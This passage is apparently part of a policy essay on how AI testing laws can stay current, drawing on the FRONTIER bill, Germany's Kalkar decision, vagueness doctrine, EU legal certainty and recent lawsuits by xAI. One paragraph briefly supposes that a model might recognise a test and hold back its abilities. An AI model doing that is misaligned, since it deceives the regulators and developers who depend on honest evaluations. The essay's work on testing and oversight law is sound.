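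The change took less than two years after legislators introduced a bill in 2021. Workable alternatives existed by then, and both animal welfare groups and companies developing the new methods wanted reform. The bill had sponsors from both parties, and Congress attached it to a large spending law that it had to pass anyway. The reform also let companies keep using animals, so its supporters didn't have to prove that one new method was better for every drug. But the FDA's regulations still mentioned animal tests, and members of Congress introduced another bill to make the agency update them.

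The open phrase from 1938 is still in the statute, and nobody had to amend it to allow organ chips. Germany's Constitutional Court saw a similar advantage in open wording in its 1978 Kalkar decision, when it warned that rigid rules could hold back nuclear safety.

Naming a specific test method in a rule is riskier for AI than for drugs, for two reasons. Ball and Ramakrishnan observe that drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, while frontier AI changes very quickly. An outdated AI test can also let a dangerous model pass, whereas the outdated drug rule mainly required tests that may have been unnecessary.

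### Ways to keep a rule current

#### Scheduled review

The FRONTIER bill, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements for safety frameworks at least once a year and make any updates the Under Secretary considers necessary or appropriate. A yearly review may be too slow, even though it is frequent for regulation. After one year at Epoch AI's rate, the $1,000 test would imitate an attacker spending $77. If the new rule took another six months to write, that figure would fall to about $21.

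The yearly review can also end without any change, and the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to explain why. The bill is stricter about the thresholds that decide which models and companies the law covers. The Under Secretary would have to review these at least every two years and publish the decision and the reasons for it. The same duty would be just as useful for the yearly review, because outsiders could then challenge a decision to leave a weak test in place.

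A more serious flaw is that the threshold review can only raise the thresholds. This protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, and it keeps ordinary models out of the law as computation gets cheaper. But the bill also requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If models trained with 10²⁵ operations became dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring them under the law without another Act of Congress. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the computation threshold.

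#### Expiry dates

An expiry date pressures the legislature or regulator to act, because the old requirement ends if they do nothing, but they may still fail to act. In July 2023, Congress let the authority for a federal chemical plant security programme lapse, and the responsible agency lost its power to inspect the plants. Developers that dislike a testing rule with an expiry date could get rid of it by delaying its replacement.

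A drafter can reduce this danger by including a fallback. The statute could say that if the regulator hasn't renewed the prescribed test after 18 months, developers must use state-of-the-art elicitation until it does. Many developers would then have a reason to support a new rule, since the fallback would be less predictable and possibly more demanding.

#### Delegated rulemaking

Letting a regulator amend the test avoids the delay of new legislation, but amendments still take time. The FRONTIER bill applies the usual federal procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments and responds to them before it issues a final rule. This often takes a year or more. Federal law lets agencies skip the comment stage for good cause, but a company can challenge that choice in court. It would be safer for the statute to let the agency temporarily increase the number of attempts or tokens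 and take comments afterwards.

Each revision also gives the few developers with the most at stake a chance to lobby. Unless the regulator has its own test results, it will mostly be choosing among their proposals.

Frequent changes to test requirements make it harder to plan and to compare models. ITPro reports that AISI kept its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly so that results from different years would remain comparable. To reduce both problems, a regulator could require developers to run the old and new versions of a test side by side for one year. It could also let developers finish under the version in force when they began testing, if they release the model within a few months.

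#### The latest version of an outside document

A statute can require developers to follow "the current edition" of a testing manual that someone else maintains. The legal duty then changes whenever the publisher revises the manual. Updates are fast because neither the legislature nor the regulator has to act, but this also lets the publisher change what the law requires.

In the United States, this can be unconstitutional if the publisher is private. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. A manual written by leading AI developers and binding on the others would raise much the same objection. In 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court upheld a telephone subsidy programme in which a private company calculated the amounts needed, because the company only advised and a federal agency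 made the decisions.

The same division of work would suit a testing manual. A private body could propose each new edition, and the regulator would adopt or reject it within, say, 60 days. A federal agency would have to make a new decision for each revision anyway, because federal regulations that refer to outside documents must name a particular edition. A manual from a government body such as NIST would avoid the problem of private lawmaking, but changes to it would still require fair notice.

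#### Effort tied to an attacker's budget

A rule could instead require the tester to spend at least as much as a specified attacker could, at current market prices and with the best publicly available tools. As computation gets cheaper, the same budget buys more of it, so the required effort rises without an amendment. The regulator would need to revise the figure only if attackers' budgets changed.

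Testers can apply such a budget without repeating every run. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) rescored completed runs as if each had stopped at a lower limit, such as $0.80. A single set of runs could therefore show a regulator what attackers with different budgets might achieve. On Cybench, success rose with spending. On a test of defensive security work, the highest-scoring model reached its score at lower cost, and models that cost more to run didn't necessarily do better.

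The rule also has to state what the attacker can do with the money. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that someone can practise repeatedly, such as breaking a password on a copied file, from attacks on live systems that lock an account after a few failures. A hundred attempts may be realistic against the copied file, but a live system may allow only one. The rule also needs to use market prices, because a developer runs its own model at cost and could otherwise report a small budget for a large amount of computation, or the reverse.

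An attacker may use the model long after the release test. If costs continued to fall 13-fold a year, $1,000 would buy in two years what costs $169,000 today. Costs would fall less for a single unchanged model, since much of the decline comes from newer models, but cheaper chips and better tools would still help the attacker. A developer that keeps control of its model can repeat the test each year, but if the weights can be downloaded, the test before release has to allow for later attackers.

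This is probably the best way to keep the level of effort current. It does not address tasks that have become too easy or dangers that nobody has listed, so a regulator would still need the power to change the tests themselves.

### Regulating the developer instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose avoiding some of these revisions by changing what triggers the law. Entity-based regulation covers a company because of the company's own characteristics and applies to its activities as a whole. Their sample clause covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion in a calendar year on developing broadly capable AI. They expect such a trigger to need far fewer changes than one based on models, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology.

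They also argue that training computation is becoming harder to define. Developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs and may eventually let models keep learning after release. A law that counts operations has to specify which of these count toward the total, and companies have a reason to choose the counting method that keeps them below the threshold. They think a trigger based on dangerous abilities would be worse, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for those abilities.

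The proposal also helps with the timing of tests. A rule that requires a test for each "new model" has to define when a modified model becomes new. A covered developer could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found and the tests it used, and report again before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. These reports would cover major new capabilities that came from improvements in the surrounding software, even if the model's weights had not changed.

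A company might try to escape regulation by dividing its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to notice among so few firms. They acknowledge that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models from smaller developers. If such models became common, a law aimed only at the largest companies would miss many of them.

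Entity-based regulation also does not settle how thoroughly models must be tested. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately take no position on what covered companies should have to do, so a $1 billion developer could still face an outdated test with 2.5 million tokens per task. Under the FRONTIER bill's combined thresholds, a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply would not be subject to the framework duty, and the Under Secretary could not change that by raising the thresholds.

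## Germany's three levels of technical demand and the Kalkar decision

A legislature can avoid repeatedly revising a fixed test by writing an open duty, but it still has to decide how much the duty demands. German safety law has long used three phrases for different levels of demand. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht) compared them in 1978 in a case about a nuclear reactor near Kalkar.

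### The three levels

| | Generally recognised rules of technology | State of the art | State of science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| German term | allgemein anerkannte Regeln der Technik | Stand der Technik | Stand von Wissenschaft und Technik |
| Whose opinion counts | Most practising engineers | Engineers working with advanced methods, even if most others don't use them yet | Scientists as well as engineers, including credible minorities |
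| Practical proof | Established use | Convincing trials, but not wide use | Scientific support, even if nobody can yet build the precaution |
| Delay behind new knowledge | Longest | Shorter | Shortest |
| What an authority or court must establish | What the majority thinks | Which advanced methods work, even where engineers disagree | Which precautions the latest research shows to be necessary |
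| Example | Energy Industry Act (power lines and gas pipes) | Federal Immission Control Act (pollution from industrial plants) | Atomic Energy Act (reactors) |

Recognised rules are the easiest level to apply. According to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), an authority only has to find out the majority opinion among practising engineers, not decide whether it is right. The disadvantage is that the law doesn't require a better method until most of the profession has accepted it.

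The state-of-the-art standard avoids much of that delay. Section 3(6) of the Federal Immission Control Act defines the state of the art as the stage of development of advanced processes, equipment or operating methods that makes a measure's practical suitability for limiting emissions, or for certain other protective purposes, appear assured. Under an annex, authorities must consider whether comparable methods have worked in operation and whether the cost is proportionate to the benefit. In his 1981 lecture *Das technische Risiko als Rechtsproblem*, Marburger explained that trials must make a method's suitability appear assured, but the method need not be common practice. So an authority has to enter the engineers' disputes and decide which side has the better evidence, rather than count opinions.

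The Atomic Energy Act sets the strictest of the three levels. Under section 7(2), no. 3, an authority may license a reactor only if the applicant has taken the precautions against damage that are necessary according to the state of science and technology. Findings from other sciences therefore count as well as those from engineering. In Marburger's view, an outsider's finding counts in principle as much as the prevailing opinion, but only if experiments support it. Without that condition, an operator might replace a proven device with a clever but untested one, and the strictest level could be less safe than the others.

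The Atomic Energy Act can require a precaution that nobody is yet able to build. Roller (2002), in *Risikovorsorge außerhalb des Störfallspektrums*, a legal opinion written for the German environment ministry, quotes the German text of the Kalkar decision, under which the applicant must take the precautions that the latest scientific findings show to be necessary. If these are not yet technically possible, the authority may not grant the licence. Donald Kommers's abridged English translation omits this passage, so a drafter who relied on the translation could mistake the Act's level of demand for a slightly stricter version of the state of the art.

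The levels are less distinct in practice. The German gas and water association DVGW reports that legal writers have counted about forty such phrases in German law, and Roller doubts that the distinction between the three levels has much practical effect. Halstenberg (2025) writes in *Weg von den allgemein anerkannten Regeln der Technik hin zu ingenieurmäßigen Lösungen* that in building law, statutory requirements already make builders largely follow the state of the art, and courts often treat up-to-date technical rulebooks as recognised rules. Even so, the three levels are useful beyond Germany. A legal opinion for the Swiss environment office BAFU found that the many technology clauses in EU and Swiss law fit the same three basic types, which differ in how widespread the required technique is.

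### The Kalkar case

On 18 December 1972, the licensing authorities granted the first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. Fast breeders can produce more nuclear fuel than they use. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the permit revoked, but the local administrative court dismissed the claim.

On appeal, the higher administrative court in Münster was concerned about how large-scale use of plutonium would affect public safety and individual freedom. It thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for fast breeders than the general wording of section 7. A German court that considers a statute unconstitutional must refer the question to the Constitutional Court, and the Münster court did so on 18 August 1977. According to *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act*, an abstract of the Münster decision,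 the court considered that section 7 conflicted with the separation of powers, parliamentary democracy and the rule of law by allowing authorities to license fast breeders.

The Constitutional Court upheld section 7 on 8 August 1978. It agreed that parliament must make the essential decisions itself, especially where they affect basic rights, and that the decision to permit nuclear power was one of them. But parliament had already made that decision in the Atomic Energy Act, which covered fast breeders and settled the main conditions for a licence. Parliament did not also have to say expressly that it accepted the risks of this type of reactor.

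The constitution may still oblige parliament to reconsider its original decision if unforeseen developments cast doubt on it. Kalkar was only a prototype, and the court expected a decision on industrial use in the 1990s at the earliest. Until then, parliament and the government were responsible for judging the uncertain consequences, and the court had no legal criteria for replacing their judgement with its own. By the same reasoning, a legislature would itself decide whether AI developers must test, which dangers they must test for and what the consequences would be, but it could leave the number of attempts to a regulator.

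In the farmer's case, the court also considered whether section 7 was worded precisely enough. It held that statutes may use undefined legal terms, and that the necessary precision depends on the subject and on how intensively the law regulates it. It accepted that such terms have a drawback, because authorities and courts have to make up the "regulatory deficit" that parliament leaves.

On residual risk, the court held that an authority may license a reactor even though nobody can rule out future damage with absolute certainty. It required the probability of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower the more serious the possible harm. The court gave no formula for this, but keeping expected harm constant would require a disaster that killed 5,000 people to be 100 times less likely than one that killed 50. The FRONTIER bill, by contrast, would let more valuable models carry more risk.

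Marburger doubted that the demand for the best possible protection could be meant literally, because engineers can almost always add another safeguard if cost doesn't matter. In the grey area between acceptable risk and danger, Marburger would require no further precautions once damage is sufficiently unlikely and the extra safety would be out of proportion to the effort. Whether danger begins at a yearly probability of one in 100,000 or one in 10 million is a value judgement. A duty to use the best possible elicitation has the same problem as the demand for the best possible protection, because testers can almost always try something more if cost doesn't matter.

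### How rigid rules could make reactors less safe

The court accepted open wording mainly because knowledge of hazards and precautions keeps changing. If a statute listed every precaution a reactor needed and later research showed that the list was inadequate, the authority would still have to license a reactor that met it, and people living nearby would bear the extra risk until parliament changed the law. Under open wording, the authority can demand new precautions immediately. The court called this a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights" and regarded rigid rules as a step backwards for safety.

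Open wording leaves operators unsure what the authority will demand. The court answered that parliament might otherwise have to write impractical rules or none at all, and that either would eventually weaken the protection of basic rights. The law therefore has to tolerate some uncertainty, at least in such cases. This argument doesn't justify vague wording on matters where a legislature can write a workable rule, such as which test records a developer must keep. The court also left the choice between open and precise terms to parliament, so Kalkar allows open wording but doesn't require it.

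The argument is also weaker against a fixed minimum with an open duty above it, because the authority can still demand more. German nuclear law worked much like this. According to Roller, dose limits, lists of accidents and technical guidelines determined what authorities demanded in practice. But an authority can come to treat such a list as complete. In a dispute over a spent nuclear fuel store at Brunsbüttel, OVG Schleswig (2013), a higher administrative court, recorded the argument that treating the set of accidents a facility must withstand as fixed would be incompatible with Kalkar. The same objection would apply to a regulator that never looked beyond its list of AI tests.

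Marburger took the loss of legal certainty seriously and warned that a legislature can use open terms to escape political responsibility. Nolte (1984), in *Rechtliche Anforderungen an die technische Sicherheit von Kernanlagen*, adds that the content of such a duty changes automatically with scientific progress, so officials have to work it out afresh each time. This often happened in court. Opponents had challenged nine of the ten German nuclear plants under construction in 1979, and they later challenged the tenth. Political opposition to nuclear power probably explains much of this litigation, but the open wording gave the courts little guidance for settling it.

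The Kalkar reactor cost about 7 billion marks and never went into operation. The project ended in 1991.

### Who decides when experts disagree

A dispute over a planned reactor at Wyhl, in south-western Germany, showed how hard it is for courts to apply the strictest level themselves. Two courts applied the same statute and disagreed on whether the plant needed a structure to protect against a burst reactor vessel. The administrative court in Freiburg held in 1977 that it did, but the appeal court in Mannheim heard expert evidence and held that it did not.

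The Federal Administrative Court ruled on 19 December 1985 that the licensing authority has its own margin of judgement in identifying and assessing risks. Courts may not replace the executive's assessment of scientific disputes, or the resulting risk estimate, with their own, according to a summary of the ruling quoted in a legal pleading about the Biblis nuclear plant, which the physicians' organisation IPPNW published.

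In return, the authority has to investigate thoroughly. Roller explains that it must consider all scientifically defensible findings, not just the prevailing opinion, although it need not follow every isolated view. It must take account of theoretical calculations as well as engineering experience, and of possible dangers that current knowledge can neither confirm nor exclude. Where doubt remains, Roller says, it must work from the safer assumption. It has to consult scientists but make the final judgement itself. Courts can still check whether it has done this. OVG Schleswig revoked the licence for the Brunsbüttel store because the authority had not adequately investigated and assessed the risk of terrorist attacks.

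The Wyhl ruling seems to conflict with Marburger's earlier view that only experimentally tested findings count, but the two are easier to reconcile if a warning of danger needs less proof than a protective device. An untested valve can make a reactor less safe, while a mistaken warning mainly costs money. A new elicitation method is closer to a warning, because if it doesn't work, the developer has wasted some computation but still has the results of its proven methods. A legislature can therefore reasonably require developers to try new elicitation methods on weaker evidence than it would demand for a new safeguard, as long as developers keep using the proven ones.

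### The three levels applied to elicitation

Suppose a developer is testing whether a model can break into computer networks, and treats the model as dangerous if it solves at least 40% of the tasks. Three elicitation methods exist. The scores in this example are invented.

| Method | Who uses it | Model's score | Recognised rules | State of the art | Science and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
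| Ten attempts with standard tools | Most developers | 20% | Required | Required | Required |
| Runs of 50 million tokens, with summaries of earlier work | Two leading developers | 35% | Not required | Required | Required |
| Software that lets the model redesign its own way of working | The authors of one recent paper | 50% | Not required | Usually not required | Required if the finding is scientifically defensible |

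The model counts as dangerous only under the strictest level. Under the other two, the developer could release it without learning that it can solve half the tasks.

#### Recognised rules

To apply this level, an assessor must find out what most testers consider sound. That is difficult when many developers have published nothing about elicitation, and AI testing may not yet have many generally recognised rules. The level also depends on who counts as a practitioner. If most professional testers think ten attempts are too few, but their employers allow no more, surveying testers will produce a different result from surveying companies. A drafter should specify that the practitioners are the testers, since otherwise a few companies could keep the requirement low by testing little.

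#### State of the art

This level requires the long runs even though most developers don't use them. The assessor has to decide whether the two leading developers' results show that the method would work on other companies' models, and whether its cost is proportionate. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, a large developer would struggle to argue that the method is too expensive.

The method from the recent paper is harder to judge. It need not be in wide use, so a single paper could be enough if it reported convincing trials on comparable models. If the trials covered only a small model on easy tasks, as in Wei and colleagues' experiment on cheap improvements, the method's suitability for a frontier model would probably not yet appear assured.

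#### State of science and technology

At the strictest level, the paper matters even if its method isn't ready for general use, because it suggests the other scores are too low. If the finding is scientifically defensible, the developer has to use the method or show otherwise that the model lacks the ability. If the developer can do neither, perhaps because the necessary software doesn't exist yet, it has to postpone the release.

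This consequence could extend well beyond one paper. Suppose researchers concluded that a model is safe to release only after a reliable check that it did not recognise the test and hold back, and no such check existed yet. Under the "state of the art" standard, a developer could use the best check available and release the model. Under the Kalkar reading of the "science and technology" standard, an authority would have to refuse every model that needed the check. A legislature might want that result for the most dangerous abilities, but it should choose it deliberately, because such a rule could amount to a moratorium.

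### Where the EU Code of Practice fits

The Code of Practice defines state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. This is clearly stricter than recognised rules, the lowest German level, but it is harder to tell which of the two higher levels it matches. The German version of Article 55 of the AI Act suggests the middle level, because it uses the term *Stand der Technik*. However, the Code's reference to the forefront of research resembles the Atomic Energy Act's standard, the highest level, because under both a research result can matter before engineers have made it into a dependable method.

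The Code also lacks the strictest level's most distinctive feature, an express rule that a developer must hold back a model when the necessary test doesn't exist. Instead, it requires a safety margin for under-elicitation, which can lead to the same result if the margin is wide enough. The Code includes governance, while the German phrases concern technical knowledge. Its standard is probably best described as a demanding form of the state of the art that takes new research into account earlier than German law would. German case law can help explain the difference between these levels, but it doesn't bind the EU courts, which interpret EU terms independently.

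### How far the comparison with reactors holds

Reactors and frontier AI models can both cause severe harm, and in both fields knowledge of the danger can change faster than statutes do. The Kalkar decision's argument against rigid rules therefore applies well to AI, but its argument for tolerating uncertainty applies less well because it depended on who would resolve that uncertainty.

A reactor operator needed a licence from an expert public authority. The Bundesverfassungsgericht trusted the executive to assess risks and keep adjusting safety measures because the executive was better equipped than parliament to do so. Under the AI Act, the developer first decides what the state of the art requires, and the AI Office supervises that decision. California and New York leave still more to the developer. The German court expected open wording to strengthen protection, but such wording can weaken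 it when developers resolve the uncertainty themselves, because they benefit from a low score.

The Wyhl ruling would not justify deferring to a developer either. The authority's margin of judgement came with public responsibility and a duty to consider opposing scientific views, and a company that interprets an open-ended duty in its own favour has neither. The FRONTIER bill's licensed assessors would be closer to the German model, though they would be private.

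Outsiders are also less able to enforce testing requirements for AI than safety requirements for nuclear plants. The farmer at Kalkar knew the reactor would be nearby and could challenge its permit before the reactor began operating. Nolte mentions a 1967 ruling that reportedly allowed a claimant living 375 kilometres from a power plant to sue. People whom an AI-assisted attack might harm usually can't identify themselves in advance, so a regulator has to do much of the enforcement that neighbours did under German nuclear law.

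The German process was also slow. The Constitutional Court ruled more than five years after the Kalkar permit, and the final Wyhl judgment came eight years after the Freiburg court's. A reactor's basic design changes little in that time, but an AI developer may replace its model several times.

When a law leaves developers to interpret the duty first, "state of the art" is probably the best of the three levels. The statute should add that a method counts as state of the art once credible trials show it works, whether or not competitors use it. "State of science and technology" is better suited to a law that gives an expert authority power to review the research and refuse a release. Without such an authority, developers would decide which inconvenient findings were scientifically defensible.

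## Checking an open duty against vagueness and legal certainty

Under an open duty, a developer may learn how much testing the law required only when a regulator fines it for doing too little. Suppose a developer gives its model 20 million tokens per attempt, and six months later the regulator decides that the state of the art at the time of the test was 50 million. The developer can fairly object that nobody, including the regulator, could have named that figure beforehand. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

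Officials could also enforce such a duty selectively. Elicitation involves so many choices that a regulator could probably find one where any given developer fell short of the most advanced practice. If every developer is arguably in breach, officials can choose which to pursue, and they might pick a company that has criticised the government.

### Fair notice in American law

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking anyone's liberty or property without due process of law. Courts have long held that a law violates this guarantee if it is too vague to give fair notice of what it requires, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the locality. Employers paid different rates, and nobody could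 tell where the locality ended. The Court held that a law is void if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning.

"State of the art" has a similar problem, because it also refers to a practice that varies. In 2025, leading developers reported test results based on anywhere from 5 to 50 attempts, so a duty to make "the current number of attempts" would probably fail for the same reason as the Oklahoma law. A duty tied to the most advanced effective method at least indicates which end of the range matters.

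Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates business and carries only civil penalties. The U.S. Supreme Court set out this test in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), where it upheld an ordinance that required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Seventh Circuit explained in *Record Head Corp. v. Sachen* (1982) that businesses are more likely than ordinary people to know where the legal lines are, and can ask officials when they don't. Courts also accept more vagueness when a law requires that the offender acted knowingly, and less when it threatens free speech. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, describes these categories as blunt, but they favour a testing duty that applies to a few large companies and carries civil fines. If engineers could go to prison for weak elicitation, the clause would need to be much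 more precise.

Two later cases make the milder test less secure. *Johnson v. United States* (2015) concerned a law that lengthened prison sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine a typical version of the earlier crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The Court struck the provision down, but said it did not doubt the validity of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what someone actually did. A duty to test AI models is closer to those laws, because an assessor examines a real test programme. But the Court also rejected the idea that a law is valid whenever some conduct clearly violates it. The sample clause could therefore still be too vague, even if everyone agrees that one attempt on a model that refuses every request would be inadequate.

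In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Court struck down a similar definition in deportation law. Deportation is a civil matter, but its consequences are so severe that four justices applied the strict test. Justice Gorsuch, who supplied the fifth vote, doubted that civil laws should get a milder test, since civil penalties can be harsher than criminal ones. A drafter who attaches a fine of hundreds of millions of dollars to an open duty shouldn't rely entirely on the civil label to secure the milder test.

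*FCC v. Fox* (2012) limits a regulator's power to penalise past conduct under a new policy. The Federal Communications Commission had generally tolerated isolated swear words on television, but it adopted a stricter policy in 2004 and then found that earlier broadcasts had violated it. The Supreme Court set those findings aside because the broadcasters had no notice of the new policy when they aired the programmes. Similarly, an AI regulator whose guidance accepted tests of 10 million tokens in January could demand 50 million from June, but it could not safely fine a developer for running a 10-million-token test in March. *Fox* helps the developer less if the regulator never took a position and the state of the art advanced because someone published a better method.

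### Open statutes and specific orders

The closest American precedent for an open testing duty comes from computer security. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's network three times in 2008 and 2009 and obtained payment details for more than 600,000 customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued under a statute that bans unfair business practices. The test under the statute is whether a practice is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. The statute contains no specific requirements for passwords or firewalls.

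In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), the Third Circuit rejected Wyndham's argument that it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security measures the FTC required. Inside Privacy's *Third Circuit Upholds FTC’s Data Security Authority in FTC v. Wyndham* explains that this standard applies when a court defers to an agency's own interpretation. Here the court was interpreting the statute for itself, so Wyndham was entitled only to notice of the statute's general test. The court called the notice requirement "especially lax" for civil laws on economic activity, as quoted by the privacy blog TeachPrivacy. A company lacks notice only if such a law is so vague that it amounts to no rule or standard at all.

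The facts made the case easier. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had stored card numbers in readable text and let hotels use simple passwords, and the agency had advised against such practices in a 2007 guide. After the second break-in, the company could hardly claim that it had no reason to think its security was inadequate. The FTC was also not seeking a fine. *Wyndham* is therefore good support for enforcing an open duty against a developer that ignores well-known methods, but weaker support for imposing a large fine for a narrow shortfall.

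The Eleventh Circuit reached a different result in *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), because the dispute was over the wording of an order. An employee of LabMD, a medical laboratory, had installed file-sharing software that exposed the personal details of about 9,300 patients. The FTC ordered the company to maintain a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such information. The court assumed that LabMD had acted unfairly but still threw out the order, because the order didn't require the company to do, or stop doing, anything specific. If the FTC later accused LabMD of disobeying it, a judge would have had to decide at each hearing what reasonable security involved, and would have ended up supervising the company's computer department. The FTC has since written more specific orders that require measures such as encryption and yearly staff training.

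The two decisions are compatible. A legislature writes a statute for many companies whose circumstances it can't foresee, whereas an agency writes an order for one company after investigating it, so the agency has much less excuse for vagueness. If an AI regulator finds a developer's testing inadequate, an order to "use state-of-the-art elicitation" would leave the dispute unresolved. The regulator should instead order the developer to rerun Test T within 30 days on a version without safeguards, with 100 attempts at each task and 50 million tokens per attempt. An open testing duty should therefore come with a power to issue fixed orders.

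### Legal certainty in the European Union

EU law requires rules to be clear enough for people to know their obligations, especially when a breach costs them money. This requirement is stricter for rules that impose penalties. Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids convicting anyone of something that was not an offence when they did it, and the courts infer from this that the law must define offences and penalties clearly. Although Article 49 refers to criminal offences, the EU courts have also applied this principle to fines for breaches of competition law.

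In those cases, companies have seldom succeeded with this argument. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), heating-pipe makers that had fixed prices objected that the Commission had calculated their fines under harsher guidelines, which it issued after much of the price-fixing. The Court of Justice held that they should have expected fines to rise within the statutory limit, and that a law can be foreseeable even if people need legal advice to understand it, particularly if they are professionals used to acting with caution. In *AC-Treuhand* (2015), a consultancy argued that nobody could have predicted that it would be liable for organising a cartel in a market where it did no business. The Court upheld its fines because judges may clarify an offence gradually, as long as each result was reasonably foreseeable.

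*Intertanko* (2008) is even closer to a testing duty. Shipping organisations challenged a directive that required penalties for pollution caused by "serious negligence", a term the directive left undefined. The Court described serious negligence as an obvious breach of a duty of care that the person could and should have met, and found the term clear enough because the member states' legal systems already used it. In the Kalkar case, Germany's Constitutional Court had taken a similar view of undefined terms.

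Professionals have to seek advice about an unclear law, but they still bear the risk that the advice is wrong. In *Schenker* (2013), freight companies had relied on a law firm's opinion that their price agreement was legal, and the Court held that the mistaken opinion did not protect them from a fine.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently break the law. The fine can be up to 3% of the provider's worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, give the provider its preliminary findings and hear the provider's reply. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

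Given these limits and the case law, a challenge to the phrase "state of the art" itself would probably fail. It applies to a small group of expert companies, and the word "negligently" protects a provider that had no reason to know about a new method. After *Schenker*, a provider that knew about the method but thought the law didn't require it would have a weaker defence.

A challenge to a particular fine is more likely to succeed. In competition cases, the Court could draw on decades of earlier decisions, but no body of decisions yet explains how much elicitation Article 55 requires. The first fines will be easiest to defend if the failure is obvious, such as testing only a model that refuses every request. In closer cases, it is safer for the Commission to ask a provider to take specific measures under Article 93 and, if the provider doesn't, fine it under Article 101. The provider then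 knows what it has to do before it risks a penalty.

### The objection in disputes over AI laws

#### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of very large models to take "reasonable care" to avoid unreasonable risks of critical harm. Legislators adopted this wording in August 2024 to replace "reasonable assurance", which industry had criticized. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that the bill's requirements were vague and impractical. The bill's supporters answered that reasonable care is the ordinary duty in negligence law, which already applied to AI developers.

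Courts know how to apply the phrase, as the supporters said, but in negligence cases they have usually applied it to familiar activities. Few people could have said in 2024 what a reasonably careful developer does to elicit a model's abilities. The final bill reduced this problem by listing what a court should consider, including the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similar models. That list gave developers something to prepare for without prescribing a number.

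Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it selected models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them. He did not veto it for vagueness, so the veto is poor evidence that an open duty of care can't work.

#### The Code of Practice

Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. But refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Article 55 of the Act still applies to Meta, which has to interpret "state of the art" without the Code's more detailed commitments. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitment to state-of-the-art evaluations. Within a year it had challenged two American state laws as too vague.

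#### The lawsuits of 2025 and 2026

xAI's first lawsuit concerned California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data covering twelve listed topics. xAI argued that the law did not define "dataset" or "data point", and that because the list was not exhaustive, nobody could know when a summary was complete. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI had posted a limited summary one day after suing. California would not rule out enforcement, so the judge let the company sue without waiting for a penalty.

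On 4 March 2026, the judge refused to suspend the law. In extracts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he observed that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He reasoned that a law with no list of factors can be clear enough, so one with an incomplete list probably is too. The ruling was preliminary, and he allowed that further evidence could change the result. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a summary by the AI policy group CAIDP, reports that xAI appealed and filed its opening brief in May.

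The second lawsuit dealt more directly with an open duty. Colorado's AI Act required developers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by AI systems in decisions about, for example, jobs and housing. xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other claims that reasonable care was undefined. It also raised the objection about arbitrary enforcement, arguing that the state's attorney general, who would both write the detailed rules and have sole power to enforce the law, could use it against political opponents.

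No court ruled on it. A judge paused enforcement after xAI, the US Justice Department and the attorney general filed a joint motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). In May the legislature replaced much of the Act. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that the new version dropped the duty of care and that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reported that enforcement was still suspended in October. The lawsuit was one of several pressures on the legislature, which had already tried to amend the Act in 2025.

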